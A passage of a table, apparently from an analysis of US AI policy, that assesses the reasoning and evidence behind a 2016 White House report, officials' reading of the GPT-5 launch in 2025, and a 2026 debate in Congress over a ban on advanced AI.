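| White House report, 2016 | Overstated experts' agreement, and asserted that the same policies suit both outcomes | Obama left office in three months, and Biden took a different course in 2023 | Very weak, partly because inaction leaves few records |
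| Officials on GPT-5, 2025 | Treated one disappointing launch as proof about AGI | The government kept to policies it had announced before the launch | Weak |
| The American argument over a ban, 2026 | Supporters did not show that a ban would work; opponents assumed that the winner of a race would keep control | Members of Congress called for a ban, and Trump refused to slow down | Good for public statements; none so far for any law |
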